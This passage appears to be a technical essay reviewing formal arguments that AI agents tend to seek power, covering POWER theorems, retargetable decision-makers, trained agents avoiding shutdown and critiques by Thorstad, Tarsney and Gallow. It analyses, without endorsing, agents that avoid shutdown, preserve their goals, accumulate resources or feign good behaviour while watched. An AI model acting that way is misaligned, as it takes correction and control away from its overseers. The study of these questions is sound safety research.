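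Theorem 3 does cover some of those agents, but Thorstad points out that moving resources from one region to another is often harmless, and sometimes right. For example, governments tax rich cities to pay for rural hospitals. Showing that an agent threatens humanity would require showing that it would probably find it worthwhile to take so much that people permanently lost control of their future. The theorems don't establish this, since a single non-null action satisfies them.

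Thorstad also asks why anyone should expect w to be low, since the designers choose the weights and could easily make w large, which would send resources into H. This is a good reply to the case in which the agent burns everything in H. It is less convincing when people want 0101, because in that case the agent with w at 2 sent resources into H and still destroyed what people valued. A large weight helps only if the designers can also describe what people want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares believe that human preferences are too complicated for an agent to satisfy by accident, but Thorstad is right that they take this from other work and that their theorems don't support it.

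A designer could instead change how the agent makes trade-offs. Philosophers have long studied how to stop large gains for some from justifying the ruin of others, and Thorstad lists several of their proposals, including absolute prohibitions, extra weight for whoever is worst off, and a ceiling on utility. Thorstad also suggests that the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. A harmless act worth 20, with γ at 0.95, then scores 19. A dangerous act worth 100, with γ at 0.1, scores 10, so the agent rejects it. But a dangerous act worth 1,000, with the same γ, scores 100, and the agent picks it. Thorstad also considers having the agent ignore any act whose γ is below some threshold, which would rule out both dangerous acts if the agent estimated γ accurately.

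Thorstad's other complaint is that the model's agent is wise enough to overpower humanity yet doesn't understand why it shouldn't. In a later version of the argument, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that its only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a system can understand what is wrong with such a plan, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do if it could carry the plan out. In the model, an agent's choices depend on its own utility function, however well it understands ours.

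Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that powerful AI systems need not be dangerous. They think designers could give an agent the right goals for the regions where people live, or avoid building agents that maximize a utility function at all. They warn that an agent that aims only for a "good enough" result might still build another that maximizes. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, similarly suggests designing agents that violate the model's assumptions, so that they behave safely even with the wrong goals. A penalty on resource use would violate the assumption that the agent cares only about the final states of regions. Under that assumption, using resources does not in itself lower the agent's utility.

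## A model in which most reward functions favour keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed a lot about what their agent wanted, such as how much it could care about the town. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead fix an environment, consider every goal an agent could have in it, and count how many of those goals make it best to keep options open. They hoped to clear up a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek power and others who thought this worry came from imagining machines as people.

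### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes one choice after another. It consists of states, such as the rooms of a building, and actions, such as going through a door. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state.

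Like Bostrom's impatient agent, the agent usually discounts later rewards. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, staying forever in a room with a reward of 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2. If γ is 0.9, it is worth 10. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher total.

Turner and colleagues' main example has eight states, which we can picture as a building. The agent starts in a hall, where it can switch itself off permanently, go left into a lobby that leads to rooms A and B, or go right into a lobby that leads to rooms C and D. Once it leaves the hall, it can't return or cross to the other side, but it can move back and forth between the two rooms on its side. It can stay in A, C or D indefinitely, but if it enters B, it has to go to A on the next step.

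To compare positions in the building, Turner and colleagues calculate how much discounted time each policy spends in each state, which they call the policy's visit distribution. With γ at 0.5, the total is always 2 units. An agent that is off has one visit distribution, with 2 units in the off state. An agent in A has two, since it can stay in A for all 2 units or alternate between A and B, which gives 4/3 units in A and 2/3 in B. An agent in D has three. It can stay in D, alternate between D and C, or move to C and stay there, which gives 1 unit in each room. Alternating between D and C is never better than settling in the one with the higher reward, so it can be left out of the theorems.

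### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward of state s, and V*(s, γ) is the total reward the agent would collect from s onward with an optimal policy. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns a total over all future steps into an average per step. Otherwise, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

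Suppose the reward of each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that is off collects the same reward forever, and this reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in D can settle in whichever of C and D has the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the agent's POWER is 2/3. An agent in A can visit B but can't stay there, so its POWER is between these two values. It is 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and falls toward 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

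These values depend on which reward functions go into the average. If only the off state has a reward, being off has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed to define a sense in which D usually has more POWER than A, whatever reward functions someone starts with.

### A vote among rearranged rewards

They take a reward function and rearrange its numbers among the states in every possible way. For each arrangement, they check which of two states has more POWER, or which of two actions is better. A claim that one is ahead of the other holds for most reward functions if at least as many arrangements support it as contradict it, whichever reward function supplied the numbers. Arrangements that favor neither side don't count.

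For example, with γ at 0.9, a reward function might assign 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the other six. There are 28 such functions.

| Best choice in the hall | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| Right | 10 |
| Left | 8 |
| Left and right equally good | 3 |
| Switch off | 7 |

Right beats left by 10 votes to 8, and it would not lose with any other numbers. We can see why by pairing A with D, B with C, and the left lobby with the right lobby. Whenever left is better than right, swapping the rewards within each pair makes right better, so each vote for left has its own matching vote for right. Some votes for right have no matching vote for left. If the two rewards are in B and C, the swap changes nothing, and right is better because the agent can stay in C.

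Proposition 6.6 turns this into a general result about POWER. If the visit distributions available from one state include, after relabelling the states, a copy of all the worthwhile ones from another, then the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, at any discount rate. By this test, D has more POWER than A, and A has more than being off. But the arrangements that rank A above being off need not be the ones that rank D above A, so the proposition doesn't show that most arrangements rank all three in that order.

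Proposition 6.9 is the equivalent result for actions. If everything the agent could do after going left has a copy among the things it could do after going right, then going right tends to lead to more POWER. Going right also tends to be optimal, as long as the agent can't reach either side by another route. Turner and colleagues apply this to a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase at once would only remove options, so most reward functions favour leaving it intact for now.

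Large environments seldom contain such exact copies. Theorem 6.13 relaxes this requirement by letting γ go to 1, so that only the long-run average reward matters, and that depends only on where the agent ends up. In the building, the possible endings are being off, staying in A, C or D, or alternating between A and B. If one set of these endings contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining endings, most reward functions favor ending up in the larger set.

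Being off is only one of the states an agent can end up in, so most reward functions favor ending up in another. If the rewards are independent and uniform, being off is the best ending in about 24% of cases. The theorem covers only where an agent ends up, so a robot that rarely settles in the middle of a room may still pass through it. It can't pass through the off state, though, because it could never leave. For the same reason, most reward functions favor keeping Pac-Man away from the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's scoring.

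### From options to resources

Resources do not appear in these theorems. To connect the two, suppose an agent stands in a corridor of locked doors. Each door costs $10 to open and leads to a room where the agent can stay forever, and the rewards of the rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With enough money for n doors, the agent can settle in the best of n rooms. The chance that all n rewards are below x is xⁿ, so the best one averages n/(n + 1), which is the agent's POWER.

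| Doors the budget can open | POWER | Gain from one more door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

In this model, more money always brings more POWER, but with diminishing returns. An agent that goes from 9 doors to 99 has eleven times the budget but only a tenth more POWER. Estimating an agent's power from its budget would therefore be roughly right for small budgets and badly wrong for large ones.

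The share of reward functions that favor getting more money falls as the agent becomes able to open a larger share of the doors. If there are four doors and the agent can open only one, the best room is behind one of the other three for 75% of the possible reward functions, which gives the agent a reason to find another $30. If it can already open 99 doors out of 100, only 1% of reward functions give it a reason to pay for the last one.

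The doors also have to lead to different places to increase the agent's POWER. If all 99 opened onto the same room, its POWER would be 0.50, the same as with one door. Extra litres in the warehouse of pink paint add little POWER for the same reason, because each gives the agent much the same options as the one before.

### What Turner and colleagues did not prove

Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open, but they only conjecture the link to resources. They conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." Their model includes other people only as part of the environment, and they write that they don't yet understand formally if, when or why an agent that seeks POWER takes power away from others. Researchers later studied this question in experiments with two agents.

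They also did not prove that seeking POWER is always the best choice for most goals. An appendix describes an environment where it is a detour. Three rooms in a row, joined by one-way doors, give the same figures. The agent can stay in any room, and it can enter at the first or the second. From the first room it can reach all three, so its POWER there is 3/4 when γ is close to 1. From the second it can reach only two, so its POWER is 2/3. But entering at the first room is optimal only if that room is the best of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the other two-thirds, the choice with more POWER is the wrong one, because the agent loses a step by going through the first room.

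POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. To predict what an agent will probably do, a designer needs to know what share of goals favours each choice, and POWER values alone don't provide that.

The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Anyone who buys a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, so by this formula they have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define another version of POWER that depends on what the agent knows how to do. In their example, the agent can end up in five places, two of which it would almost never find by exploring at random. Its POWER is 1/2 before it knows anything, 3/4 once it knows the way to three of the places, and 5/6 once it knows the way to all five. The agent gains this power just by learning, which a meter on its computing time might show but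 a count of its money or materials would not.

Unlike the model's agents, real ones also usually see only part of their surroundings, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to still hold in such cases, and two later papers drop some of the model's assumptions.

### Agents that do not optimize

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result doesn't require an optimal agent. In its version of Pac-Man, the game can end with a ghost, an apple or a cherry. Suppose these endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Across the six possible orders, we can compare how likely different decision rules are to choose a fruit and to choose the ghost.

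| Decision rule | Fruit more likely | Ghost more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 orders | 2 orders | None |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 orders | 2 orders | None |
| Choose at random among endings worth at least 3 | 2 orders | None | 4 orders |
| Choose any ending at random | 6 orders | None | None |

Every rule in the table tends to lead to a fruit, even the one that picks the worst ending, because there are two fruits and only one ghost. The tendency can be weak, though, since an agent that accepts anything worth at least 3 is as likely to die as to live in four of the six orders.

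Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its settings, such as the utilities, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that for every setting under which the rule chooses from set A, there are n rearrangements of that setting under which it chooses from set B, and none of these overlap. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A, so at least n/(n + 1) of the settings that favor one set or the other favor B. This fraction has the same form as the POWER of an agent with n doors, but it is a share of settings, not an average reward. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always picks the ghost, because that rule is not retargetable.

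Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. The player can see far more screens outside the first room than inside it, so an agent whose goal is to reach a particular screen usually has to leave. An early learning method called DQN explores too poorly to get out, whatever the rewards. A better method, Go-Explore, can find its way through the level, and changing the rewards can send it to different places. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will be more retargetable and will therefore produce agents with a stronger tendency to seek power.

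Whether the theorem predicts power-seeking depends on what someone can retarget. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down the ladder on its first move, and it has four other moves. If the settings determine which ending the agent aims for, most settings make it climb down, because staying alive leads to more endings. If they determine only which button it presses, four-fifths of them make it press something else, and it dies. The same theorem covers both cases, and it predicts power-seeking only for systems that choose actions by their distant results.

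### Agents that have been through training

Developers train agents before deploying them, and training rules out many goals, so a deployed agent's goal is not a random draw from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals that would explain how the agent behaved in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. In a game called CoinRun, for example, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, which during training is always at the end of the level. Its behavior fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

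Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent into a new situation where it can accept or avoid being shut down. Shutdown gives its reward once, but the agent can keep returning to some of the other new states. If the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state whose repeated visits are worth more to the agent than a single visit. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and one such state, the agent can collect the higher reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown. Since neither state came up in training, the changed goal fits the agent's training just as well as the original.

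With n states of this kind, every goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that don't, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set make the agent avoid shutdown. Nine such states would give 90%. The agent also has to be patient enough. If it takes two steps to reach a state and two more for each return, the discounted number of visits is γ/(1 − γ²). This is 4.7 when γ is 0.9, but when γ is 0.5 it is 0.67, less than one visit, so the swap might not be enough to make the agent avoid shutdown.

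Krakovna and Kramar list what they assume:

- The agent learns a goal in training, in the form of a reward function.
- Training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The theorem depends heavily on the last assumption, which allows the swap. This assumption also means that training had no bearing on the rewards in the new situation. The theorem would not cover an agent that had practiced accepting shutdown thousands of times if the agent might face those shutdown states again. The result is best read as a warning about situations that training left out altogether.

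### Thorstad on shutdown and takeover

Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not about taking permanent control from people. They would explain why people might be unable to stop an agent that was already taking over, but not why it would start. An agent might want to stay in a good position for a benign reason, such as saving the whales.

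Thorstad also doubts that taking over would keep more options open. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that an agent that disempowers people has fewer others to interact with, which closes off some options. And an agent may like having options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

This is a strong objection to using the model as evidence of catastrophe, and Turner and colleagues themselves say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. The objection is weaker against the idea that resources are a sign of power, which requires only that resources give an agent options, as they do in the corridor and wherever money can pay for different things. Tarsney, who drops the assumption that rewards add up over time, also concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But the objection leaves the step from an agent's options to its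 effects on other people without support.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that if the theorems were a good guide to behavior, the danger would be easy to remove. Thorstad's example replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move from any state to any other, but it only does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the rest of the building. By the reasoning of Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then favor going to Dreamland. If Dreamland has 96 states where the agent can stay, the rest of the environment has four, and all the rewards are independent and uniform, a patient agent ends up in Dreamland 96% of the time.

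Turner and colleagues could accept this, in which case developers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could reply that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but thinks it undermines the whole method. If it doesn't matter whether shutdown is one state or a thousand, we can't learn much from the fact that someone drew it as one.

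The best response is to be stricter about which rearrangements count. An agent that wants paperclips gets none in any part of Dreamland, so all the states there have the same reward for it, and Dreamland is no more attractive than a single off state. The definition of retargetability allows this stricter approach, because it counts a rearrangement only if the result is still a goal the agent might have. A reward function that assigned a high reward to sheep number 41 and none to sheep number 42 would not qualify.

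This prevents the theorems from yielding absurd predictions, but someone has to decide which states an agent would regard as different before counting anything. Making that decision requires some knowledge of what agents want. It is easy for paperclips and sheep but much harder for an AI agent choosing between, say, being shut down and several ways of keeping a copy of itself running.

### What the rearrangements have to do with a real agent

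Thorstad's remaining objection applies to the vote itself. Suppose an agent in the building values being off at 3, A and B at 2, C and D at 1, and everything else at 0. It will switch itself off. If we swap the values of being off and D, it will go right instead, and if we swap those of being off and A, it will go left. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the number of other possible arrangements of values doesn't affect its behavior.

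The vote would still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements. Thorstad doubts this, and gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to arrange these values among the four acts, and 18 of them give a crime the highest value. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Similarly, if an AI system has a reasonable capacity to learn values and is trained in a reasonable environment, its good values are not just luck.

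Thorstad also argues in the earlier working paper that Turner and colleagues assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices those people actually make. If the theorems show only that agents designed without any judgment would be dangerous, we can conclude only that designers should use some judgment.

One possible answer is that the vote reflects what an observer knows about the agent, not the agent itself. Tarsney treats all arrangements of an agent's utilities as equally likely because this expresses complete ignorance of its goals. Turner and colleagues similarly say that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions of their theorems. But they add that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.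 An observer who knows how an agent was trained has no reason to weight every arrangement equally.

Krakovna and Kramar give a better answer, because they start from training and find that power-seeking persists after it. CoinRun shows that training can leave a goal undetermined. Thorstad discusses a similar case, in which an agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect the keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems train on a wider range of situations, and that a language model trained on text about nearly everything is less likely to make this one.

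Alexander Turner, the lead author of both earlier papers, has since moved closer to Thorstad's view. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner criticizes researchers for assuming that training with rewards creates a system that seeks rewards. In modern methods, a reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. Turner also criticizes counting possible systems to predict how a trained one will behave, and jokingly includes the two power-seeking papers among the irrelevant examples of this practice. In one example, a network trains on 992 of 100 million addition problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so counting would suggest that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks learn to add.

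A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* objects that the people best known for counting arguments about AI don't endorse counting functions in this way. That objection doesn't defend the power-seeking theorems, which do count reward functions. The addition example rules out treating the count of reward functions as a forecast, because it shows that training can reliably pick something extremely rare among the possibilities. It doesn't show whether training favours goals that lead to power-seeking or ones that don't.

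*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect the former. An agent with a bad goal may understand that its supervisors will penalize bad behavior, and so behave well while they are watching. It then earns high rewards, and training strengthens the bad goal that led it to behave well. This argument doesn't depend on how many rearrangements of a reward function favor keeping options open, but it does assume an agent that already has a bad goal and understands its own situation.

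Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likewise expects agents that plan in pursuit of bad goals to have a reason to seek power, because power is useful. But Carlsmith allows that it may not be very hard to train them not to. The process that produced humans often rewarded seeking power, and no one tried to prevent it, whereas AI developers can try.

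## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown

Turner and colleagues counted reward functions to learn something about agents whose goals nobody knows. How much anyone can say about such agents depends on how strong a claim they want to make. Thorstad separates three claims that often share the name of instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as money and power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
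- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** those agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, using the word "implying". But Thorstad would refuse to rob a bank however useful the money would be, so Goal Realization doesn't establish Goal Pursuit. People also pursue money by earning a salary, so Goal Pursuit doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either.

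Slightly wrong goals are also not enough to make an agent dangerous. In Thorstad's example, an AI system that places a little too much value on people drinking green tea is mistaken but not a threat. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about people losing control, or have another goal that could outweigh that loss, as the factory's need for copper outweighed the town.

A resource penalty has a purpose whenever agents would otherwise gather more resources than their owners want. Goal Pursuit is enough for that, so the penalty's purpose doesn't depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

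### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney looks for a version of Goal Pursuit that holds in any environment and for any agent that maximizes expected utility, whatever it wants. The agent moves through a decision tree in which each branch is settled either by its own choice or by chance, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice it might face, so it gives each outcome a definite probability. Tarsney calls these probabilities, taken together, a lottery. The agent can bring about only some lotteries from each position in the tree, and a more powerful position gives it a wider range.

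Suppose the company's cars will all end up pink, blue or green, and an observer doesn't know which color the agent wants. Tarsney represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, the same idea as Turner and colleagues' rearrangements. It must also leave every range of utilities possible and practically never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would have no goals. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

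An ordering of positions counts as convergent if it helps predict the agent's choices. Given any two positions, the ordering is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose it, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each result has to hold for every random draw that meets the conditions.

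Tarsney tests four ways of ranking position A above position B:

| Ordering | A has more power than B when | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | From any lottery in B, A lets the agent shift a little probability from any outcome to any other | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds once we swap the names of some outcomes in B | Weak |
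| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds once we swap the names of some outcomes in B | Strict |

Suppose an agent chooses between a position where it can have pink or blue and one where it can have pink, blue or green, so the second set of options includes the first. If no two colors tie, a third of random agents like green best and always choose the larger set. The others are indifferent between the two sets and pick at random, so two-thirds of all agents choose the larger set. Survival roughly fits this ordering by inclusion, because a dead agent is left with one lottery over outcomes, and a living one could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

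Swapping the names of outcomes allows many more comparisons but weakens the result. Suppose going left gives a 1/2 chance of pink, 1/3 of blue and 1/6 of green. Going right lets the agent choose between two lotteries. The first gives a 1/2 chance of blue, 1/3 of pink and 1/6 of green, and the second gives a 2/3 chance of blue and 1/6 each of pink and green. Swapping pink and blue turns the left lottery into the first one on the right, so the right side offers a renamed copy of the left lottery plus one more. But an agent that prefers pink to blue goes left, and one that prefers blue to pink goes right. If those preferences are equally likely, so are the two directions, because the extra lottery only helps agents that would go right without it.

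### Where money fits

An all-purpose resource such as money fits interiority, the only ordering with an absolute result. Suppose there are three colors, and a small budget lets an agent give any one of them a 50% chance, with 25% for each of the others. A larger budget raises the chosen color to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the others. An agent that values the colors at 1, 0.5 and 0 has an expected utility of 0.625 with the small budget and 0.925 with the large one. For an agent that values them at 1, 1 and 0, expected utility rises from 0.75 to 0.95. The larger budget gives a higher expected utility to every agent that isn't indifferent among all three colors, whichever it prefers.

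Every agent gains from the money, so every agent would take some risk to get it. If failure would leave the cars in the agent's least favorite color, the first agent would accept up to about a 32% chance of failure, and the second up to about 21%.

Tarsney warns that treating money this way involves "quite a bit of idealization", because it assumes money helps with every possible goal. Most real choices also involve a trade-off. An agent that spends a week earning money can't spend that week painting, so the richer position doesn't offer everything the poorer one did.

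The ordering also stops applying once the agent can guarantee even one thing about the outcome. If the small budget already lets the agent rule out green, more money can't make green less likely, so an agent that only wants to avoid green has no use for a larger budget.

### Why no single measure of power works

Under all four orderings, many pairs of positions can't be compared. Tarsney proves this is unavoidable, because no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, can be even weakly convergent.

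For three colors, the proof compares two options. The agent can rule out one color, which leaves each of the other two with a 1/2 chance. Or it can raise one color's chance to 3/5, which leaves each of the other two with 1/5.

| Agent | Utilities | Rule out one color | Raise one color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The easily pleased agent dislikes only one color and wants protection from it, while the hard-to-please agent likes only one color and wants a better chance of getting it. A method of drawing agents at random could treat all colors alike and leave every kind of agent possible, yet still produce almost only easily pleased agents. Another such method could produce almost only hard-to-please ones. Ranking either option above the other gives the wrong prediction for one of these methods, and ranking them equally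 misses a strong preference under both.

Suppose the agent values its favorite color at 1, its least favorite at 0 and the middle one at m. Ruling out a color is then worth 1/2 + m/2 and raising one is worth 3/5 + m/5, so ruling out is better whenever m is above 1/3. To predict the agent's choice, an observer therefore needs to know whether m is above 1/3, but not which color is the agent's favorite.

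One measure Tarsney considers is the highest probability the agent could give to an event, such as "pink" or "pink or green", averaged over all events. In this example it is higher for ruling out a color (0.69) than for raising one (0.65), so predictions based on it are wrong for every hard-to-please agent. Turner and colleagues' POWER ranks every state, but only after someone chooses which reward functions to average over.

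Anyone who tries to judge an agent's power from its spending faces the same problem. An insurance policy that protects against the worst outcomes can cost the same as a risky investment that raises the chance of the best one, and how much either is worth depends on the agent's goals.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney argues that prediction becomes easier when an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power guarantees an agent its favorite outcome, so no position can be better for it, whatever its goals. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the probabilities an agent can give to outcomes makes only a small change in its expected utility.

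Suppose the agent could make any one color 98% likely, leaving a 1% chance for each of the other two. The hard-to-please agent's expected utility would be 0.98, far above the 0.6 it could get before. The easily pleased agent's would be 0.99, slightly below the 1 it gets by ruling out the color it dislikes. Tarsney allows for cases like this, where an agent's prospects are already excellent, and for cases where seeking power has major drawbacks.

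The prediction is therefore strongest for a superhuman agent with a good chance of controlling almost everything. It is much weaker if AI agents live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people control only a small part of what happens. Seeking power in such a world is risky, and it rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own conduct. An agent with a strong enough aversion to gaining power would refuse it even when it was useful, so no form of power would be absolutely convergent. But someone who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it, so power might still be the more likely choice overall.

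### Three biases in random desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes that an agent may care how an outcome comes about, so each possible outcome is a complete history of the world, including what the agent did. Pink cars bought with borrowed money and pink cars bought with stolen money are different outcomes. Two different acts then never lead to the same outcome, so one act's possible outcomes can't include the other's. Inclusion and interiority therefore no longer apply, and neither does Tarsney's absolute result.

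For the sake of argument, Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that these would be random unless people designed them carefully. A number represents how well each possible history would satisfy the agent. An observer who doesn't know the agent's desires expects the same number on average for every history, and considers numbers above and below that average equally likely. Learning how much the agent likes one history gives the observer no information about how much it likes any other.

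Under these assumptions, a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, and the same is true of any two complete plans. But Gallow finds three biases that make some options more likely than others when the agent has more than two options, or when one choice leads to another.

One is toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many histories, and averages are seldom extreme. For the same reason, a student who takes one exam is more likely to have the best average in the class, or the worst, than a student who takes ten. If the random numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

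√(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where the p's are the probabilities of the histories it could lead to. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely results. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. There is also a lower limit. Among n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the agent's choice, which is 25% for three acts. So in a one-off choice among three acts, none can be more than 50% likely.

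The agent is also biased toward keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. Keeping them lets it choose whichever of two histories it prefers, while changing them leads to only one. If the values it assigns to the three histories have the same distribution, it keeps its desires two-thirds of the time.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to one of its goals. This may be right about an agent whose goals drift. But the agent in Gallow's example decides whether to change its desires while it still has the old ones, and it judges both options by them.

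The last bias, which can be large, is toward choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes, the first is the best only 10% of the time, so the agent has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day. Turner and colleagues found a similar tendency to keep options open.

### Why Gallow does not call this power-seeking

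Gallow sees no general reason to think that an agent leaves less to chance by gathering resources. An agent that improves its own mind might leave more to chance, because it can't know in advance what a smarter version of itself would do. A plan to eliminate people would depend on how they responded, even though a world without them might be more predictable.

An agent can be biased toward acts that might lead to further choices, even if those acts might also kill it and leave it with none. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so an agent that picks a whole plan at the start is more likely to play.

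An agent can also be biased toward an act and still be very unlikely to do it. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Similarly, an agent could be more likely to attack people than to take up gardening, and still be unlikely to do either.

Gallow agrees with Thorstad that useful things aren't always worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Some people have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligence would find resources much easier to acquire than humans do. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that the drawbacks of acquiring resources are small without knowing the agent's desires. This seems too strong, because a machine that needs less time and energy to mine a ton of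 copper has more of both left for whatever it does want. But an agent might still dislike mining itself.

### Are similar outcomes valued alike?

In the online discussion of Gallow's draft, one commenter objected to relying on the equal odds between any two plans, because two complete plans might be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the best plans begin with the same step. The commenter imagined an agent that makes a million small changes to the world and can use its first step to improve its technology, making every later change ten times as large.

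For example, a robot can make ten moves of up to 1 cm each along a line. Or it can use its first move to fit larger wheels, then make up to nine moves of exactly 10 cm each. Its goal is to end as close as possible to a target spot, which is equally likely to be anywhere within 100 cm on either side of its starting point. The wheels get it closer to any spot more than 15 cm from the start, so they are the better choice for 85% of possible goals.

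Gallow replied in that discussion that two biases have opposite effects. More plans may begin with better technology, but their results are harder to predict, and it isn't clear which bias is stronger. The commenter then proposed a version in which every result is certain and better technology doesn't change the number of available actions. Neither bias applies in that version, and roughly the same is true of the robot.

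The robot favors wheels because it doesn't care how it reaches a spot and likes spots near its favorite almost as much. The assumption of independent desires rules out both reasons. The robot might then love a spot, hate the one next to it, and feel differently about each if it arrived on larger wheels, so fitting the wheels would be no more attractive than any other first move.

Several commenters rejected this assumption because they thought an agent should value similar worlds similarly. Gallow answered that the assumption was the most natural way to represent complete ignorance, and asked critics to suggest a better one. Another commenter thought that all talk of random goals was arbitrary, and that the only meaningful distribution of goals is the one that results from how developers train AI systems.

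The objection to independence is strong, at least for agents that people build to do jobs. An agent that wants pink cars values thousands of histories in which the cars end up pink about equally, and money helps it reach more of them. Gallow's failure to find a bias toward resources is therefore weak evidence about such an agent. But the objection supports the case for resource-seeking only by assuming something about the agent's goals, which the original argument was supposed to avoid.

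### What it means to promote a goal

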